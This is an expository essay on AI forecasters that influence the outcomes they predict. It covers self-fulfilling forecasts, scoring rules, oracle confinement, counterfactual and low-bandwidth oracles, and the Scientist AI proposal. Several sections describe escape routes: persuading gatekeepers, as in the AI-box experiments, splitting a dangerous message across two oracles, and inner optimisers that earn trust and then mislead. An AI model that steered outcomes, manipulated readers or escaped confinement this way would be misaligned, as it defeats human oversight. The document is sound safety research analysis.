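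The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, which each program played against its past self. Cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. The programs were supposed to optimize only for the current round, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway, even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program which cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit when selection happens.

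A similar correlation can mislead a single program even without selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Setting a system to ignore the future therefore does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small classifier chose which type of article to show in the top position, and readers became more interested in whatever it showed. Readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the classifier's accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, only one type of reader usually remained. Once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, classifiers trained this way caused more change than equally accurate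 ones trained without it.

The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real news sites change their readers. It does show that a different training procedure can increase this effect even when the measure of success stays the same.

A remedy called context swapping rotates the programs through several copies of the environment, so a program that makes the next round easier benefits whichever program takes its place. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal, though programs in some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

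### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored these possibilities in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which the people responsible for a powerful general forecasting system argue about what it will do.

An intern points out that if the system says stocks will rise, they will rise. Many forecasts could come true like this, so the system would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves each of the system's answers towards what happened. Like the traffic app, the system might cycle through forecasts or wander among them without ever reaching a self-fulfilling one.

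An economist compares the system to a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Traders profit by knowing something that others do not, and one way to do that is to cause an event that others don't expect. Some users of PredictIt, a political betting site, have done something similar by publishing fake polls to fool other traders. If strategies inside the system competed for influence in the same way, they might gain by making events harder for their rivals to predict.

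Demski later wrote that he was very uncertain about all this and did not confidently endorse any character's view. The story's characters make different assumptions about training, and the bank example supports more than one of them. The mathematician is right about refitting to past results, while the intern's worry applies to a system that compares forecasts by how well they would score once published.

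Readers of the story disagreed about whether a predictor would recognise itself in the world it was predicting. One argued that the predictor would treat the forecasting machine on the desk like any other object, and that it could not use its own answer as evidence because it would still be computing it. Another replied that training favours simple networks, and that a network would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to model the machine that makes them. The first reader answered that sharing machinery would not lead the predictor to identify the machine's outputs as its own.

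A predictor that deliberately picks the forecast with the best consequences for its score would need to represent the effects of its own answer, which is the first of the three conditions for steering the world through answers. But retraining and selection can shift the world even if the predictor doesn't represent these effects. For example, if someone often does what a predictor forecasts, the predictor learns their habits, its forecasts reinforce those habits, and the person becomes steadily easier to predict.

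### What a better scoring rule can fix

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error has this property, and so does the cross-entropy loss that trains the scan classifier. But the guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the bank example it does, so squared error rewards the wrong forecast.

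Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail without that assumption, even with a single fixed point and a world that dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if f is a smooth function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes.

The coin from earlier, with a chance of heads of 0.6 + 0.2p, shows why. Moving the forecast from its fixed point at 0.75 to 0.76 raises the true chance to 0.752. The forecast is then wrong by 0.008, which adds 0.00006 to the expected squared error. But the coin has also become more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.0010. Close to a fixed point, the error added by a small shift in the forecast grows with the square of the shift, while the reduction from greater predictability usually grows in direct proportion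 to it.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) examines whether audits could deter such lies. He assumes that a forecaster faces an expected penalty that increases with the distance between the forecast and the original probability. Suppose the original chance of an event is 0.3, and publishing a forecast moves that chance halfway to the forecast value. The best-scoring report is 0 without an audit, 0.1 with an expected penalty of half the squared distance, and 0.28 with a penalty ten times as large. Larger penalties bring the report closer to 0.3, but Chan proves that under a strictly proper scoring rule, no finite penalty makes the best report equal the original probability unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

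Which lie benefits the forecaster depends on how people react to the forecast. If they move towards it, the forecaster gains by exaggerating. But if a near-certain forecast of victory leads a candidate's supporters to stay at home, the forecaster gains by understating the candidate's chances.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster the same amount regardless of the outcome, so that only the audit penalty depends on the forecast. This works in his model, but the auditor must be able to tell how far a forecast was from the truth. If the auditor already knew the original probability, there would be little need for a forecaster. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

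Oesterheld and colleagues found a different solution for events with two possible outcomes. If forecasts have a known limit on how strongly they affect the event, one can design a scoring rule under which the highest-scoring forecasts are as close to accurate as desired. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for being accurate when the probability is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. A network trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small.

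With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible, and some inaccuracy always remains. When a forecast has little influence, the smallest error that any proper scoring rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

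These results concern an ideal forecaster who knows exactly how the world will react and chooses the report with the highest expected score. They do not show that a network trained by gradient descent on past data would choose its predictions this way. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that repeated retraining leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, because each update treats the latest outcomes as given. In their model, a prediction market also produces nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price.

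### Setting predictors against each other

A decision-maker can ask what would happen under each possible action, instead of asking what will happen. This removes the forecast's influence, through the choice of action, on the outcome it predicts, provided each action is described in enough detail. But the predictor can now affect which action the decision-maker chooses.

Hudson (2024) explains the difficulty in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In the bank's case, the example becomes a regulator choosing between two rescue plans. Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of saving the bank, and plan B has 25 per cent. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

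If the predictor is honest, the regulator chooses plan A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely claims that plan A has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the regulator chooses plan B. The predictor's honest forecast for plan B has a higher expected score, −0.56, because failure under plan B is easier to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast, since the regulator never tries plan A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can ensure that the decision-maker always takes the best action, unless the rule treats some outcomes as better than others.

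Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one relative to the others. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the regulator towards a more predictable plan, because the event becomes just as easy for its rival to predict.

The regulator also needs a suitable way to handle disagreement, such as using the most favourable forecast for each plan. If one predictor gives plan A a 20 per cent chance and the other gives it 50, the regulator still chooses plan A. The liar's expected score is then −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing its own forecasts, the regulator chooses the best plan and the predictors report accurately on it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum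 rules can achieve this, so a developer would have to introduce the competition deliberately.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If the predictors all shared the same false belief about plan A, competition would not expose it. The list of actions can also be too coarse. In Hudson's example, someone chooses between restaurants based on how much they are predicted to enjoy each one, but the forecast can still influence what they order there.

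Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained the networks to account for how their forecasts would affect the decision. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their forecasts across all eight actions got worse. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

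Ordinary training on past data does not include that deliberate step, but Hudson lists four ways steering might arise without it. A predictor might contain an inner optimiser that compares forecasts by their expected score. Selection might favour steering, either as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues or through competition between companies. A predictor trained only on past data might start to steer once it was deployed and had information showing that it could influence events. Future developers might use training methods that do not rely on gradients. Selection has the most direct experimental support of the four, though only in small simulations.

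In a second experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to steer the decision. He compared making the networks compete with removing the part of the training signal that passed through the decision-maker's choice. The two methods worked equally well when each network competed against an identical copy of itself. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the steering faster and further.

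## Designs meant to keep a predictor without a stake in outcomes

Hudson's training method discourages steering by making predictors compete. Other designs use a single predictor. Some confine it, some remove any reward for influencing people, and one recent proposal tries to train a predictor that never develops a preference about outcomes.

### Confining an oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, and found that even this kind of AI presents considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes physical confinement as the easier part. Engineers can build the machine without moving parts, shield its room and surround it with explosives. But its answers still have to reach people, and a system far better at persuasion than any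 human might talk someone into releasing it.

The companion paper supports this with informal experiments by Yudkowsky. He played the confined AI, and another person would win $10 by refusing to let him out. He persuaded the other person to release him in three of five attempts. The experiments show that text alone can change the mind of someone who has a reason to refuse, though five conversations between humans can't establish what a machine would do.

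Other precautions can supplement the box. Limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows any attempt at persuasion, and resetting it after each question disrupts some long-term plans. People can ask several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie works only if they all tell the same one. They can also check a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If 1 answer in 100 is false, checking 1,000 will almost certainly reveal the problem. If the oracle lies once in 100,000 answers, the same check has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

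The companion paper argues that oracles are still worth pursuing because a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous agent. People with opposing politics or different religions would want an agent to pursue different things, but they could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

The scan classifier already meets several of these conditions, since it has no memory and only three labels. But confinement guards against motivations, which the classifier doesn't have, and it doesn't keep a doctor from trusting a wrong score.

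### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the reason to manipulate people instead of the opportunity. They assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises its reward and can give at least one answer that would lead to its release. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
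2. The oracle answers, and a random event determines whether the system erases the answer.
3. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If it does not, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × S

where I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because answers have readers only when I is 0. When I is 1, the answer cannot affect the outcome, so the scoring rule again rewards an honest forecast. The oracle has to choose its answer before the random event, so people end up reading answers chosen as if nobody would read them.

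In the bank example, suppose 10 per cent of banks fail when the service publishes nothing. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 0.1, and once depositors read this, 18 per cent of the banks would fail. The forecast would be too low by eight percentage points, but training does not push it towards 0.5, as refitting did, or towards 0 or 1, as selection did.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For the same company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but the training did not reward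 the network for finding it. The experiment illustrates what this kind of training teaches, but the network was far too simple to test whether the design would restrain a manipulative system.

The design has several limitations. If the system erases 1 answer in 100, a network must answer 500,000 questions to get 5,000 training examples. The automated scorer must also be able to find out what happened. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer has been erased. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

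The forecast people receive also describes a world in which nobody read it. This is useful for warnings, because readers learn what would go wrong if nobody read the forecast and can act to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about predictions of future risks. It also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning, so real answers don't have to be thrown away, but safety then depends on the system planning within that model.

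### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. It receives its reward after people have read and acted on the answer, so it still has an incentive to influence events, but the list limits its ability to do so.

The reward must cover one question at a time, or the oracle might give a series of harmless answers that together form a dangerous message. Two oracles could also form such a message between them. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message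 that leads people to release them both.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. An oracle asked which share will rise most might choose one that investors will buy because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

Judging the answers to some questions also requires a comparison. If an oracle picks the most promising research project and its owners fund only that one, they will never find out whether another would have done better. They could also fund a randomly chosen project and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

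### Separating claims from facts

A counterfactual oracle might still want to escape, even though it would gain nothing by trying. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want to train a predictor that would be very unlikely to develop such a preference. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, works with several of his co-authors at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. The main component of their design, Scientist AI, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

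Bengio and colleagues think language models can acquire goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their drives, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for how its outputs affect the people who judge them. Scientist AI, the design Bengio's group proposes, has a separate measure against each of these.

Contextualisation is meant to prevent imitation by labelling every item of training data as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. For example, the false statement in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true record that the society made this claim in 2025.

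The predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Suppose a new drug has an even chance of working, and its manufacturer would announce success with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.6 if it did not. A model that imitates the manufacturer would predict an announcement of success with probability 0.75. Given such an announcement, the probability that the drug works is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6. An ordinary language model can learn the probability of the announcement without representing the probability that the drug works. In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer must include "the drug works" among the possible explanations, so training also adjusts the probability of that statement.

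The network is trained to make all these probabilities match a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, which weights possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. It then raises the weight of models that explain the data well. The training objective reaches zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is impossible in practice, so the network can only approximate it.

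Christiano argued that the simplest explanations of some data might contain scheming agents, and a prior that favours short descriptions would favour those explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may include models of malicious agents, but point out that predicting an agent is different from being one. They argue that if such an explanation became likely, an honest predictor would report a high risk of harm. This reply assumes that the explanation would predict the agent's harmful acts, but Christiano's agents would gain trust with correct predictions and then supply a false one.

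### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop a predictor from learning from the effects of its forecasts. Training may penalise the predictor for forecasting an outcome badly, but not for causing it. This rule applies to the loss, the parameter updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. Choosing between bank forecasters by the results of their forecasts would break it.

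The effects of published forecasts can still enter a later training run as ordinary data. In the bank example, this could restart the drift towards 0.5 if the data recorded only which banks had failed. If the data also recorded what the service had published, the predictor could learn how forecasts affect failures.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariant training mathematically, using rearrangements of the future that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way.

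They use a marker that moves left or right along a line to show what such a symmetry can prevent. If the predictor publishes a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the marker will step right, that becomes the true chance. The predictor could therefore steer the marker while making only accurate forecasts. But if it has to treat left and right symmetrically, and it publishes 60 per cent when the marker is five steps left of zero, it must publish 40 per cent when the marker is five steps right of zero. It can't consistently push the marker towards a point ten steps right of zero, because that would require more than 50 per cent in both places.

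Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still push the marker towards zero from both sides, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. They do not expect every network to be symmetrical during training, because ordinary errors can be lopsided. They require only that the training process not itself add a preference.

### Predictions as interventions

Scientist AI treats its own published predictions as interventions, meaning actions that set a value from outside. A high published forecast that a bank will fail might ordinarily be evidence that the bank was already weak. But if the predictor supposes that someone set the forecast to 0.9, the forecast gives no new evidence about the bank's past and affects only what depositors do next.

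The predictor can therefore estimate the chance of failure for each forecast the service might publish. Code outside the network then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication, which is 0.5 in the bank example. If there are several, the code chooses by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to being correct.

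The whole system can then choose between outcomes, while the predictor only describes them. If the possible forecasts were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, a system with a rule to minimise bank failures would publish 0.1. People would have written that preference into the code, where an auditor could find and change it.

### The guardrail and the scaffold

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the risk of a specified harm with and without the release. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 10 per cent if the system withholds the forecast, which gives log-odds of −2.2. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 raises the chance to 50 per cent, which gives log-odds of 0. If the guardrail allows log-odds to rise by at most 0.5, it withholds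 the forecast, because publishing would raise them by 2.2.

Withholding an answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which may not be true in an emergency ward. Small risks can also accumulate. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and the effects added up, a risk of 0.1 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if its estimates matched the posterior.

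The scaffold around the predictor could search databases or run simulations. It could also ask a separate, untrusted AI agent to propose actions, then use the predictor to reject dangerous ones. Any agency belongs in the scaffold, so the complete system could be an agent even if the predictor was not.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could fail if training produced a predictor that systematically underestimated them. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit, as judged by the posterior. Their main theorem is

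chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad both depend on sorting predictors into bands with similar losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

In every band that training could reach, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to reach each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

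With invented numbers, the bound could look like this:

| C_bad | R_shell | Bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1, which rules nothing out |

The theorem is only useful if both terms are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues do not prove that they are. They argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. For example, suppose a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 predictor in 100 made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

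Bengio and colleagues say this calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The calculation's result depends heavily on that assumption, though. One set of parameters produces all 10,000 judgements, so a single flaw, such as misreading a common form of flattery, could cause many of the mistakes at once. If 1 predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that caused all the mistakes, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000. An inner optimiser with a harmful goal would also coordinate its mistakes.

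The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This could happen if networks that contain a general search algorithm are both easier to train and more often dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether features that affect training, such as the size of the gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous.

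They say neither term can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that a claimed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the value correct.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The bound holds | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
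| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved, if the predictor converges on the posterior |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| The predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| A guardrail based on the posterior keeps total risk acceptable | Assumed |

A simpler argument does not rely on the claims about C_bad. If the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and a guardrail based on the posterior is safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. But this gives no assurance about a real network, because its training always stops before that limit.

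### Inner optimisers and unreported knowledge

One objection is that training could still produce an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network that matched the posterior exactly could not follow a separate strategy. Until training reaches that match, an inner optimiser could cause harm only by making coordinated errors. Their design requires training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so errors on those questions increase the loss. However, a network that got only a tiny fraction of them wrong could still have a low loss. For such a network, the argument depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

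A related problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. A network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose radiologists had overlooked faint tumours in many of the training scans. A classifier might detect such a tumour in its middle layers and still output "clear", because that is what the radiologists would have written. Similarly, Sandmann and colleagues found winning moves in the chess network's middle layers that the network then dropped.

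Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by distinguishing "the patient has a tumour" from "a radiologist would report a tumour". The Explainer must also state its reasons as sentences, and the predictor assigns each reason a probability that affects the final answer. Training penalises reasons that don't fit together or don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues admit that information the network can't express in words might never appear in these explanations. They argue that their safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because hidden information is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors.

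### Whether such a system could compete

The remaining objection, which Gwern shares, is that agents would outperform a predictor that takes no actions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can gather information and use tools, as long as training rewards any learned tool-using component for better predictions and not for effects on the world. They also argue that a good enough Scientist AI would retain all the information needed to predict text like an ordinary language model, though they have not tested this.

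The restrictions could still be a burden on developers. The predictor does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to contextualise a huge amount of data and train a new model. They also couldn't use reinforcement learning on real tasks to improve the predictor itself. A developer under commercial pressure might keep the scaffold and guardrail but replace the predictor with an ordinary model trained by reward, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

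Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. Deciding which records count as facts is difficult, and an error there would change the posterior. The researchers leave it to future work to test contextualisation and to check whether the predictor becomes suitably cautious.

### Harms that do not need a motive

The safety bound covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own misalignment. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it would not cover a missed tumour or a false match that led to a wrongful arrest. It also excludes cases like the false missile alarm of 1983, in which one wrong reading could have been enough to cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues do not assess the safety of agents built around the predictor, or of several predictors interacting. Designers also have to specify which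 harms the guardrail should prevent.

The bound doesn't cover misuse either, and a result from October 2026 suggests that giving an AI better motives could not fully solve that problem. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that advises a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. The AI cannot tell them apart, so both can see and interpret its advice.

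They proved that, for a broad class of such games, advice good enough to give the defender the best strategy also lets the attacker work out their own, provided the attacker can perform certain calculations and is at least as capable as the defender. An AI that fully helps the defender in every one of these games therefore can't deny the attacker full help in any of them.

In a simpler example, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each gets half on average. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises the defender's share to three-quarters, but telling both leaves it at half. In some other games, publishing only part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker.

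Mattsson and colleagues also question whether anyone could build an isolated oracle. They ask why a highly capable system would not act directly or try to escape its containment, citing the 2012 work on confinement. Consequence-invariant training is meant to answer that objection, because a predictor without preferences would have no reason to escape. The impossibility result would still hold, because it does not depend on the AI wanting anything for itself. In the model, the AI could avoid the trade-off if it knew whom it was advising. Mattsson and colleagues therefore suggest screening users, though an attacker could behave like a defender until the advice was valuable enough to exploit.
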